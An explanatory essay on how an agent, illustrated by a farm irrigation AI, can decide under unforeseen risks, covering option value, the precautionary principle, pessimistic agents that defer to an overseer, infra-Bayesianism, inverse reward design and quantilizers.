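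Some things are unpredictable even for an agent with unlimited computing power. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every $T$ days, starts at $\epsilon$ and makes the forecast useless once it reaches $E$, the forecast lasts

$$t = T \log_2\!\left(\frac{E}{\epsilon}\right)$$

Measurements 1,000 times as precise therefore extend a forecast by only about ten times the period in which its error doubles. For example, Heninger and Johnson, in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, put the useful limit of weather forecasts at about ten days, though this figure comes from a 2012 book and may be out of date.

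A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post argued that a capable agent doesn't need to predict everything, because it can steer towards situations it can handle. A good pinball player, for instance, keeps the ball away from the parts of the table where its path is hardest to control. Heninger and Johnson also accept that the long-run statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable. These are good points about effects the agent monitors, but it can't steer away from a danger that its model leaves out.

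The agent's main difficulty on the farm is that it learns from what has already happened, while greater capability lets it do things that nobody has done before. Chaos is a smaller problem, since a good enough model could predict the seawater. Marklund and colleagues see the ability to do new things as the great promise of superintelligent AI, meaning AI that is better than people at almost everything. A better model makes such an agent safer only if the model improves faster than the agent's plans move away from the evidence. Weapons designers understood nuclear explosions far better in 1954 than in 1940, but no smaller test had shown them where Castle Bravo's fallout would land.

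## When is it better to wait than to act irreversibly?

Waiting can be better than acting irreversibly, even when acting now has a positive expected value, because the agent may learn something that changes its decision. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, applied this idea to natural areas whose future value is uncertain. A society that preserves a wilderness can still build there if it later finds that few people value it, but a society that builds first can't get the wilderness back. Later information is therefore more useful to the society that preserved the area. Economists call the extra value of the reversible choice "option value" or "quasi-option value".

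Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, argued that planners who replace each uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible option too often. His example was a plan to destroy public forests for a ring road around Paris. The point holds even for planners who are neutral about risk, meaning that they value a 50% chance of gaining 100 as highly as a certain gain of 50. According to the OECD, waiting has option value only if the outcome is uncertain, the action is irreversible and there is an opportunity to learn.

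### What a year's delay is worth to the farm

To take simpler figures for the irrigation agent, suppose the new pumping scheme would gain the farm 100 units in total, but the agent estimates a 5% chance that it would also cause a permanent loss of 3,000. Adopting it now is worth $100 - 0.05 \times 3{,}000 = -50$, compared with 0 for never adopting it.

The agent could also continue the present pumping for another year and take measurements. The delay would reduce the gain from 100 to 90. If the danger is real, the measurements reveal it with probability $q$, and they never give a false alarm. The agent adopts the scheme at the end of the year unless the measurements reveal the danger.

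| Situation | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No danger | 0.95 | 90 |
| Danger, with a warning | $0.05q$ | 0 |
| Danger, without a warning | $0.05(1-q)$ | −2,910 |

Multiplying each result by its probability and adding them up gives

$$85.5 - 145.5(1-q) = -60 + 145.5q$$

Waiting is better than adopting the scheme at once if $q$ is above about 0.07, but it is better than never adopting it only if $q$ is above about 0.41. After a year without a warning, adopting the scheme would risk 3,000 units to gain 90, which makes sense only if the remaining chance of disaster is below 3%. Measurements with a 41% chance of revealing the danger lower the risk from 5% to about 3% if they give no warning. If $q$ is zero, waiting reduces the gain and leaves the risk unchanged.

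Option value can also reverse a decision that looks favourable. If the chance of disaster were 2%, adopting the scheme now would be worth 40, so an agent that considered only "now" and "never" would go ahead. Waiting would be worth $30 + 58.2q$, where $q$ is the chance that the measurements would reveal the danger, or about 59 if that chance were even. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the general rule that one should invest only when the loss from deferring exceeds the expected value of the information. Here the delay loses 10 and the information is worth $58.2q$, so the agent should go ahead at once only if $q$ is below about 0.17.

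The result depends on how much value is lost by waiting and how reliable the warnings are. With a 5% chance of disaster, a loss of 40 instead of 10 from waiting would raise the required $q$ from 0.41 to 0.61. If the loss were 10 but the measurements gave a false alarm in one safe case out of ten, the required $q$ would be 0.47.

The same method shows when to stop waiting. Suppose $q$ is 0.8 and each further year of waiting reduces the possible gain by another 10. A year without a warning lowers the chance of disaster from 5% to about 1%. Adopting the scheme is then worth 59, but measuring for a second year is worth 73. After a second year without a warning, adopting it is worth 74. A third year would reduce the possible gain to at most 70, so the agent should act. This assumes that the second year's measurements could detect what the first year's missed. If the instruments are in the wrong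 place, or measure the wrong thing, repeating the measurements adds almost nothing.

### When waiting teaches nothing

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive over time whether or not anyone developed the land. That assumption is plausible for the farm if hydrologists are studying similar coasts, or if the agent can drill test wells. But if the agent can learn how the aquifer responds to heavier pumping only by pumping more, it won't find out by pumping at the ordinary rate for another year.

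The agent could then try heavy pumping at one well that the farm could do without. This small gamble might inform the larger decision if the well is separate enough from the rest of the aquifer. But a small trial can mislead, as the Nevada fallout pattern did before Castle Bravo. If neither waiting nor a safe trial can reveal anything, the agent has to use the evidence it already has to decide whether to adopt the scheme.

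The theory is simplest when the choice is all or nothing. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) proves that option value can't exceed the value of information in the whole decision, but some of its conclusions need changing when people can choose how much to develop. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognised. That case can fail when decision-makers are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. For example, a farm that can barely feed its workers this year may be unable to give up income for later flexibility.

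### Weighing an outcome that the agent can't describe

An agent that has never thought of seawater doesn't have the three numbers this calculation uses. If it gives the disaster zero probability, waiting appears to lose 10 units and bring no benefit. Option value can therefore help only an agent that at least suspects its list of outcomes is incomplete.

An agent can represent this suspicion by adding a catch-all, an outcome labelled "something else happens". Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two versions. An objective catch-all covers every possibility the agent has left out. They doubt that an agent could make sense of this, because it would need some idea of the complete set of possibilities, including those it can't describe. A subjective catch-all covers only what the agent suspects it has missed. They think this is much like the vague categories people use every day, such as "some unusual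 road incident" when deciding whether to cycle to work.

In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson defends catch-alls more broadly and argues that standard Bayesian theory already handles new ideas well. On this view, an agent that thinks of a new possibility is drawing a finer distinction within something it had already allowed for. If de Canson is right, an agent can use a catch-all without a new theory of probability, but it still has to decide how probable the catch-all is.

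Steele and Stefánsson apply their catch-all to solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. A policymaker might prefer to go ahead in every situation she can describe, yet refuse overall because she expects the catch-all, "something else", to be very bad. Her choice is consistent with maximising expected value only if she expects the catch-all to be bad enough to outweigh all the favourable cases.

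An artificial agent has to work in the opposite direction, from numbers to a choice. Suppose the new pumping scheme gains 100 units in every case that the agent can describe. If "something else" means a net loss of 3,000, the agent should refuse the scheme once it gives that catch-all a probability above 3.2%. If it means a loss of 500, the threshold is 16.7%. The difficulty is that the probability and the size of the loss are both guesses, so the agent can justify either choice by adjusting them.

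Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, offer a rule for an agent that has just discovered a new possibility. When the new possibility takes some of the probability, the old ones should keep their relative sizes. If $P$ is the agent's probability before the discovery and $P^+$ its probability afterwards, then for any two old possibilities $A$ and $B$ that exclude each other,

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{P^+(A)}{P^+(B)}$$

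For example, suppose the agent gives the scheme an 80% chance of performing as predicted and a 20% chance of doing slightly worse. If it then learns about seawater and gives that a 10% chance, the other two figures fall to 72% and 18%. Karni and Vierø also cover the discovery of new links between actions and consequences, where an event the agent had ruled out becomes possible. The farm's problem may be of this kind, because the agent may know about heavy pumping and ruined soil but not that the first can lead to the second.

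Steele and Stefánsson show that the rule fails when the new idea bears on the old ones. In their example, a man's partner tells him she is working late, but he sees her enter his best friend's house and concludes they are having an affair. Another friend suggests they may be planning his birthday party. An affair now seems less likely relative to an ordinary friendship, so the ratio between the probabilities of the two old explanations has rightly changed. The rule also applies only after the discovery, and does not specify how much probability the new possibility should get.

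An agent deciding whether to wait has to value unknown consequences before discovering them. Karni and Vierø (2014) show how to assign a value to consequences that an agent can't imagine and that may not exist. Steele and Stefánsson interpret a later version of this work as measuring how much the agent generally likes surprises. They think an agent can do better by using ordinary evidence, such as how the unforeseen effects of past major technologies turned out.

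Side effects that a model leaves out can be good or bad. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the people who chose it over coal didn't consider climate change, which turned out to be one of the best reasons for their choice. In the 1920s, Australia released a moth to eat an invasive cactus. The moth destroyed the cactus as planned, but some other introduced species became serious problems. An agent that gives a large negative value to every catch-all for unforeseen effects would have rejected both projects.

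The most useful suggestion may come from scenario planning, which tries to cover the range of possible futures without describing each one. The irrigation agent could divide "something else" by results instead of causes, into cases where the soil loses a tenth, half or all of its fertility. The agent can calculate the value of each case without knowing that salt might cause the loss. It would still have to guess the probabilities, and it could miss harm to things its objective doesn't count, such as a neighbour's drinking water.

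Steele and Stefánsson also propose a consistency requirement called Awareness Reflection. If an agent expects only to become more aware, its present probability for any claim should equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. An agent that expects to find the scheme more dangerous next year should therefore already consider it more dangerous. In the two-year example, the agent has a 4% chance of getting a warning in the first year, which would make it certain of disaster. It has a 96% chance of getting no warning, which would lower its estimate to about 1%. The average is still 5%. Waiting is valuable because the agent's estimate may move far enough to change its decision, even though the agent can't predict the direction. The requirement can expose inconsistent guesses, but consistent ones can still be badly wrong.

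### The precautionary principle

Lawyers and governments have tried to guard against poorly understood harm without calculating probabilities, using versions of the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The 1998 Wingspread statement goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

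Philosophers have often interpreted the principle as maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives a simple example of where this goes wrong. One option yields 7 or 6, and the other yields 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first option to avoid a worst case that is only one unit lower, even if the 15 is almost certain. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore proposed in 2006 that people should use maximin only under four conditions:

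1. They have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable results.
4. The outcomes they consider are realistic.

The farm seems to meet the first three conditions. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the effects of pumping at the new rate, the farm can do without a 10% larger harvest, and ruined soil would be unacceptable. The fourth condition, a realistic possibility of harm, is harder to meet. Hopster reports that scholars on all sides agree precaution requires it, since otherwise people would have to guard against every fantasy. But nobody can show that seawater is a realistic threat before thinking of it. The agent could apply the condition to a vaguer claim, such as "pumping at an untried rate could damage the soil in some way", and support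 it with examples of other aquifers. This seems reasonable, but vaguer claims cover more activities.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Greg Bognar considers Gardiner's rule redundant. He argues that an agent without reliable probabilities can treat the outcomes as equally likely and maximise expected value, which leads to the same choices in the cases the rule covers. One reply is that this treats real ignorance as if the odds were known, as in a game of dice. The result also depends on how finely the agent divides the outcomes. If the irrigation agent lists only "safe" and "ruined", each gets 50%, and the scheme is worth $100 - 3{,}000/2 = -1{,}400$, so the agent rejects it. If it lists 39 safe outcomes and one ruinous one, the scheme is worth $100 - 3{,}000/40 = 25$, so the agent goes ahead.

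*There is no core to precaution* (2009) objects that no single rule covers all sensible caution, and that a set of practices from navigation matches people's intuitions better than Gardiner's rule. Supporters of worst-case reasoning also disagree about its basis. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* identifies two justifications: pessimism about unknown probabilities, and extra weight on bad outcomes even when their probabilities are known. Better evidence about probabilities would weaken only the first. Option value depends on neither justification, so even an agent that rejects the precautionary principle has a reason to act later if it can learn enough by waiting.

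### The harm done by not acting

Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because it forbids both acting and refraining. He means a principle that demands regulation whenever an activity might cause harm, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. Testing new medicines for years protects patients from unsafe drugs but delays treatment for people who need them. Banning nuclear power removes the risk of a reactor accident but may mean burning more coal.

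His example of arsenic in American drinking water shows how the risks of regulation can add up. Each year, a stricter limit would cost more than $200 million and might save from 5 to more than 100 lives. But higher costs might force some local water systems to close, and people would then dig private wells containing far more arsenic. The spending may also cause deaths by making people poorer. One disputed estimate is that one person dies for every $7.25 million spent on regulation, which would mean almost 30 deaths a year.

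Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people focus on some risks and overlook others. They notice losses from a change more than missed benefits, and they fear new dangers more than familiar ones. An optimiser could have a similar bias if its designers always treated the present situation as safe.

Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that Sunstein is attacking an extreme version. Most versions apply only to severe harm, and the risks of acting and not acting are rarely equal. In many historical cases, including asbestos, governments waited for proof and acted too late. The defenders are right that the principle doesn't have to be paralysing, but they then need to compare the risks on both sides, as Sunstein recommends. He doesn't object to weaker versions, which say only that governments may act before harm is certain.

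In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein proposes a narrower principle of his own. He argues that regulators who know little about the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm should pay for an option to prevent it later, a position close to Arrow and Fisher's. He also recommends special precautions against worst cases when the outcome could be catastrophic. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), he adds that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because nobody can go back in time. The death of a patient waiting for a drug is as permanent as the ruin of a field.

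Precautions can also be irreversible. Option value favours whichever choice is easier to reverse, which isn't always the one that looks cautious. The OECD notes that equipment built for one purpose is hard to convert to another. If the farm had to build an expensive desalination plant to guard against salt, it would have a reason to wait for better evidence first.

Sometimes doing nothing also risks an irreversible loss. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a lake that seems to be dying. Treating it with iron acetate would harm the animals that drink from it, at a cost of 5, while the death of the lake would cost 12. Scientists disagree about whether the treatment is necessary, unnecessary or useless:

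| Choice | Treatment is necessary and works | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the lake | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin guards against the worst result, so it recommends doing nothing, which at worst gives −12, compared with −17 for treating the lake. Another rule, minimax regret, compares each result with the best one possible in the same situation and chooses the action whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. Doing nothing could fall short by 7 and treating the lake by at most 5, so this rule recommends treatment. Both rules look cautious, but neither takes account of the chance to find out which scientists are right while the lake can still be saved.

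### Jonathan Schell on gambling with extinction

In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), the journalist Jonathan Schell argued that people should treat the possibility of human extinction from nuclear war, morally, as if it were a certainty, because nobody would ever get another chance. He accepted that scientists couldn't say whether a nuclear war would kill everyone. They knew too little about the Earth's living systems, and with only one Earth they couldn't run the experiment. But he denied that this uncertainty justified taking the risk.

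Schell relied heavily on the danger to the ozone layer, and scientists' estimates of that danger have changed several times since. But his argument depends only on some credible chance that nuclear war would cause extinction, by whatever mechanism, so it is unusually relevant to effects that nobody has modelled.

A government that treated any possibility of extinction as a certainty would have no reason to prefer a one in a billion chance of extinction to a one in ten chance. Schell supported his argument with the mathematical comparison that a fraction of infinity is still infinity. But this makes the problem worse, because every option with any chance of extinction then has the same infinite expected loss. Nobody can reduce the chance of extinction to exactly zero, so nobody can use the comparison to choose between options.

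His point about having no second chance is much stronger. Extinction destroys every later option, including the option to learn from the mistake. Even a risk-neutral agent should therefore count the whole future as part of the loss and be willing to give up a great deal to reduce the risk slightly. Because this argument doesn't assume an infinite loss, the agent can still prefer a smaller risk to a larger one.

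Schell wanted governments to begin removing the nuclear threat at once rather than wait, because the weapons already existed and he thought leaving them in place was the gamble. Defenders of nuclear deterrence reply that the weapons prevent wars between major powers, and that disarmament could lead to a large war in which both sides raced to rebuild them. To answer this, Schell would have to show that keeping the weapons carries the greater risk of extinction, which he can't do by treating both risks as certainties.

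## Does planning for the worst case protect against unmodelled effects?

An optimiser can't follow Schell's argument or the precautionary principle until somebody turns either into a calculation. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) offers the most relevant of several proposed ways to do this. It proves that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even if nobody has described the event to it. The result therefore covers harms that nobody has thought of. But the agent also avoids harmless novelties, and no computer could run the most general version of it.

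### How the pessimistic agent chooses

The agent starts with a list of world models, which may be infinite, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step it makes four calculations:

1. It takes models in order of probability, most probable first, until their combined probability exceeds a fixed number $\beta$ between 0 and 1.
2. For each policy, it finds the lowest value that any of the selected models predicts.
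3. It picks the policy whose lowest value is highest.
4. It compares this value with what a human overseer might achieve, and sometimes hands over the decision.

If $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the set of selected models, the agent's policy is

$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V(\pi, \nu)$$

Suppose the agent has three models and can take a new action or a familiar one. Values run from 0 to 1.

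| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Value of the new action | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Value of the familiar action | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

At $\beta = 0.95$, Model A alone doesn't exceed the threshold, so the agent adds Model B, which brings the total to 0.98. The worst value of the new action is then 0.7, and the agent takes that action. At $\beta = 0.99$, the agent must also add Model C. The worst value of the new action falls to 0, so the agent takes the familiar action.

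An agent that averaged over the models would value the new action at 0.866. It would switch to the familiar action only if Model C's probability rose above about 32%. The pessimistic agent uses a model's probability only to decide whether to include the model in its set. Once included, Model C affects the agent's choice as much at 2% as it would at 90%.

The agent keeps a second list, of guesses about how the overseer behaves, to decide when to ask the overseer to act. It draws one guess and one world model at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well the overseer would do in that world. It asks if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. In the example with $\beta = 0.99$, suppose the agent is sure that the overseer would take the new action, and draws the margin uniformly between 0 and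 2. It then asks about 14% of the time. If the overseer takes the new action and the rewards continue, this refutes Model C, and the agent can take the new action itself.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the overseer, and that its chance of asking falls towards zero. It can also do better. In one of their examples, the overseer tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which earns twice the reward of the other. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time. These results hold in the limit and put no bound on how long the agent takes to catch up.

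### Why the agent need not know what could go wrong

Let $E$ be an event that has not yet happened, such as "pumping faster than anyone has pumped on this coast". Let $\mu$ be the true environment, and let $\mu_E$ be an altered copy that behaves exactly like $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then pays no reward ever again. If $w$ stands for a model's starting probability, the theorem is

$$P(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}) \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}, \qquad c_E = \frac{w(\mu_E)}{w(\mu)}$$

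The proof depends on the altered copy, $\mu_E$, which makes the same predictions as $\mu$ until $E$ happens, so no evidence before then can change the ratio between their probabilities. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the agent's selected set therefore includes $\mu_E$. According to $\mu_E$, any action that brings about $E$ is worth nothing, so the agent prefers any action whose worst-case value is above zero. If there is no such action, it asks the overseer. The remaining risk is that misleading evidence makes $\mu$, and with it $\mu_E$, so improbable that $\mu_E$ drops out of the set. A standard inequality limits this risk by guaranteeing that the true model's probability has at most a 1 in $c$ chance of ever falling to $1/c$ of its starting value.

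The irrigation agent would not need to know about salt or aquifers to benefit from this. Its list would only have to include a model in which pumping at an untried rate ends all future harvests for no stated reason. Decades of good harvests at the ordinary rate would not be evidence against that model.

The theorem assumes that the agent's list contains the true environment and that its guesses about the overseer include the overseer's real behaviour. The list must also contain every model that a computer can run within certain limits of time and memory, and recognising $E$ must be possible within those limits. True rewards must always exceed some small positive number. The theorem covers only the agent's actions, so the overseer can still cause the event.

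Assuming that the true environment is on the agent's list seems to remove the original problem, which was that the list was incomplete. Cohen and Hutter answer that the list can include every environment a computer could simulate. The assumption is then very weak, but the agent can't do the calculation with a list that large.

### How much pessimism is enough?

Suppose the overseer has acted for long enough that the true model's probability is close to 1. Suppose each extra bit of a model's code halves its starting probability, and that describing $E$ takes 20 extra bits. Then $c_E$ is about one in a million. To keep the risk of causing $E$ below 1%, $\beta$ must be at least about 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the overseer act first to raise the true model's probability, but doing so doesn't raise $c_E$.

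An agent this pessimistic has to take a huge number of strange models seriously, including one altered copy for the first harvest above 101 units and another for the fortieth year of ordinary pumping. When every available action is new in some easily described way, every worst-case value is zero and the agent has to ask the overseer. Cohen and Hutter prove that this happens only a finite number of times. Each time the overseer acts and the rewards continue, another altered copy is ruled out, and only a limited number can have started with much probability. But a finite number of requests could still take up all thirty years of the farm's plan.

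Designers can make the agent more useful by lowering $\beta$, which leaves it free to cause events that take longer to describe. A dangerous event might well take a long time to describe. "Seawater enters the aquifer" would need a great deal of code, because the agent would have to simulate the rock. The farm is protected because "pump faster than before" needs very little code, and an agent that never pumps faster than before never draws in the seawater. The rule works well when a simple novelty comes before the harm, but badly when the harm follows from an unlucky combination of individually familiar actions.

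Cohen and Hutter mention experiments from 2003 in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. They think a 99% pessimistic agent could still be very useful, because it could exploit any pattern it was 99% sure of, and people often overlook such patterns. Their argument is plausible at 99% pessimism, but the bound seems to require far more.

The theorem also doesn't come with a practical algorithm for a powerful agent. The calculation is feasible only for a very simple list of models, and the theorem no longer applies if that list lacks both the true environment and its altered copies, as it may.

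### When the truth is outside every precise hypothesis

A Bayesian agent can do very badly when none of the hypotheses it considers is true. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) describes an agent that assumes every toss of a coin has the same unknown chance of heads, when the coin actually gives one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. However much data it has seen, the agent ends each run by assigning a probability of about two-thirds to the side that just came up. That side then doesn't appear at all in the next run, which is twice as long.

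*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, writing as Vanessa and Diffractor, 2020) proposed a theory for agents in this position. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. In an interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy gives the example of a world that produces an endless sequence of zeros and ones. The hypothesis that every second digit is zero is the set of all distributions that make those digits zero, whatever probabilities they assign to the others. The agent can learn and use this pattern without predicting the other digits.

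The agent scores each policy by its worst expected result within the set. Gelb illustrates the advantage with a bet. There are two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. A very good predictor chooses which one to ask, and the agent wins \$1.10 if it answers correctly and loses \$1 if it doesn't. A Bayesian agent that ignores how the predictor chooses expects to win half the time and accepts. But the predictor asks a question the agent will get wrong if there is one, and three times out of four there is, so the agent loses 47.5 cents per bet on average. An infra-Bayesian agent leaves open how the predictor chooses, finds that the worst case is a loss, and refuses. A search through thousands of plans poses a similar problem because of the optimiser's curse.

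Kosoy and Appel also had to change how the agent learns. Suppose the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In one possible environment, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the other, it earns 0.5 whenever the coin shows tails, and when the coin shows heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Before the toss, the plan with the best worst case is to say "tails" whatever the coin shows, which guarantees an average of 0.5. Naming the side that came up guarantees only 0.25. But once the coin shows heads, both answers have a worst case of 0, so an agent that considers only the present situation has no reason to follow its plan. An infra-Bayesian agent sticks to the plan because it records the reward it would have earned in each environment if the coin had shown tails, and includes this in its calculation.

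In the farm example, infra-Bayesianism gives a value to the catch-all "something else happens", which previously had none. One hypothesis could be that the new scheme yields 3,300 units over thirty years. Another could match the first on the present pumping but leave the result of heavier pumping entirely open. The worst result under this open hypothesis is no harvest, so the agent can value it at zero without knowing about salt. But the agent still weights its hypotheses by probability. If it gives the open hypothesis 5%, the new scheme scores $0.95 \times 3{,}300 = 3{,}135$, more than the 3,000 units from the present pumping. It refuses the scheme only if the open hypothesis gets more than about 9%. Cohen and Hutter's agent would refuse even at 5% if $\beta$ were at least 0.95.

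Kosoy's guarantee applies if the real world lies inside at least one of the sets. This is much easier to satisfy than having the exact truth on a list of hypotheses, because a set can correctly describe pumping at ordinary rates and leave the effects of heavier pumping open. But somebody still has to decide what to leave open, and if every hypothesis makes a definite and wrong prediction about heavier pumping, the agent is no better off than it would be with a list.

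### The first working infra-Bayesian agent

In May 2026, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian agent, described in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. They tested it mostly on "bandits", a standard task in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot-machine arms with unknown chances of paying out. When the agent had ordinary probabilities for everything, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent, as it should.

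In the next task, an unknown mechanism reset the chances each round, between 30% and 70% for the first arm and between 40% and 80% for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed it at least a 40% chance. The Bayesian agents were each certain of one extreme combination of chances, and some of them chose the first arm. The comparison is weak because, as Aryal and colleagues point out, a Bayesian agent that treated all the combinations as equally likely would also choose the second arm. The infra-Bayesian agent also made the best choice in Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box according to what it expects the agent to do.

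The most informative task contained traps. One arm gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%. In a "risky" world, the 70% arm also had a small chance of subtracting 1,000 units. The Bayesian agents started with a fixed probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent planned for whichever kind of world was worse. "Greedy" agents always chose the arm that looked best, and "Thompson" agents chose according to a randomly drawn hypothesis. Loss is the expected shortfall against an agent that knows everything about the world.

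| Agent | Risky worlds | Risky worlds assumed | Catastrophe rate | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesian | 99% | No figure | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 99% | 0.075 | 28.8 |
| Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 1% | 0.645 | 595.2 |
| Infra-Bayesian | 1% | No figure | 0 | 39.6 |
| Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |
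| Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 1% | 0.015 | 1.6 |

In risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as the best Bayesian agent and far better than the agents that wrongly expected safety. In mostly safe worlds, its median loss was about 100 times that of the greedy Bayesian agent. The figures are consistent with runs of 100 choices and a loss of 0.4 each time the agent chose the worse arm, so in a typical safe world it chose the worse arm 99 times out of 100.

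The Bayesian agents also failed because they initially gave risky worlds a very low probability. The losses imply that the trap went off on about 1% of pulls. At that rate, a greedy agent that knew which arm gave rewards more often would avoid that arm if it gave risky worlds a probability above about 4%. A Bayesian agent with moderate doubts about the arm's safety could therefore have avoided most of the losses.

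All the agents also had the trap among their hypotheses, so the experiment tested wrong probabilities, not missing effects. And it covered only "stateless" problems, in which a choice doesn't change the situation the agent faces next. A loss of 1,000 units is severe, but it doesn't carry over into the next round, as ruined soil would on a farm. Aryal and colleagues say the method has yet to be extended to decisions with several steps and to larger sets of hypotheses.

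### Planning for the worst about what people want

Worst-case planning can also deal with ignorance of values. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target while keeping to dirt paths and off the grass. She doesn't anticipate that the robot might meet lava, so her reward function gives lava no sensible value. A robot that took the function literally might drive into it.

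Inverse reward design treats Alice's reward function as evidence about what she wants in the kind of place she had in mind. That place had no lava, so a function that punished lava would have led to the same behaviour there as one that rewarded it. Both therefore remain plausible. The robot draws a sample of plausible reward functions and picks the route with the best worst case:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\ \min_{w}\ w^{\top}\phi(\xi)$$

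Here $\phi(\xi)$ lists the features of route $\xi$, such as how much grass it crosses, and $w$ gives the weight that one plausible reward function puts on each feature.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds where lava covered 5% of the squares. In the harder version, the robot had no category for lava, only 50 sensor readings for each square. It still learned to avoid lava when Alice's reward was based directly on the readings. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because lava had to be given one of those labels. This is a warning about world models in general, because if a model puts something new in a familiar category, a cautious planner that relies on the model may take no precautions against it.

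Worst-case planning over rewards also needs a reference point. If the designers happen to describe one option with all zeros, its value is zero under every reward function, so the robot picks it unless the alternative is better under every plausible function. The method worked best when zero stood for the average features of the places Alice had planned for, which made the robot try to stay close to its behaviour there.

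The robot avoids an unexpected pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect asking the designer questions to help more than caution alone. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) adds such questions and lets new features appear along the way. Its agent needed about 40 rounds of inference to reach its best performance, compared with at most 30 when it knew all the features from the start. While the agent was still very unsure of the reward, cautious planning cut the variance of its results by almost half.

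The method would do little for the irrigation agent. If the agent describes pumping by a single number and uses a linear reward function, it applies the weight it learned at ordinary pumping rates to higher ones, so it doesn't treat the new scheme as unfamiliar. The agent also doesn't measure salt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a set of candidate rewards that includes something close to the true one.

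### Quantilizers: choosing among ordinary actions

Another approach is to limit how far the agent can depart from ordinary behaviour. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called her version a quantilizer. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts with a distribution of actions, such as the actions people would probably take. It ranks these actions by predicted value and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. With $q = 0.1$, it samples from the best-looking 10%.

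If people take action $a$ with probability $D(a)$, the quantilizer takes it with probability $Q(a)$, which is at most $D(a)/q$. For any harm $C(a)$ that is never negative,

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,C(a)\ \le\ \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,C(a)$$

The expected harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times the harm that ordinary behaviour would do. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ does at most 10 times as much harm on average, and one with $q = 0.01$ at most 100 times as much. This is one of the few guarantees that hold for effects outside every model, because nobody has to know what the harm is. But it offers little protection unless ordinary behaviour rarely causes the harm. If people would choose a ruinous plan once in 10,000 decisions, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ might choose it once in 100.

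The guarantee is much weaker when decisions repeat, as MIRI acknowledges. Suppose farm managers have a one-in-ten chance of pumping heavily each year, independent of other years, and salt arrives only after six consecutive years of heavy pumping. They would have a one-in-a-million chance of pumping heavily throughout a given six-year period. A quantilizer that chose afresh each year with $q = 0.1$ would pump heavily every time, because heavy pumping has the highest predicted harvest. Choosing a whole six-year plan at once would limit the risk to 10 times the managers' risk again.

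*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also requires the omitted effects to be harms, or at least not unlimited benefits. If they can be extremely good or extremely bad, ordinary behaviour may look safe on average only because large benefits offset large harms. The top 10% of actions might include the harms but not the benefits, so only exact imitation has a guarantee in this case.

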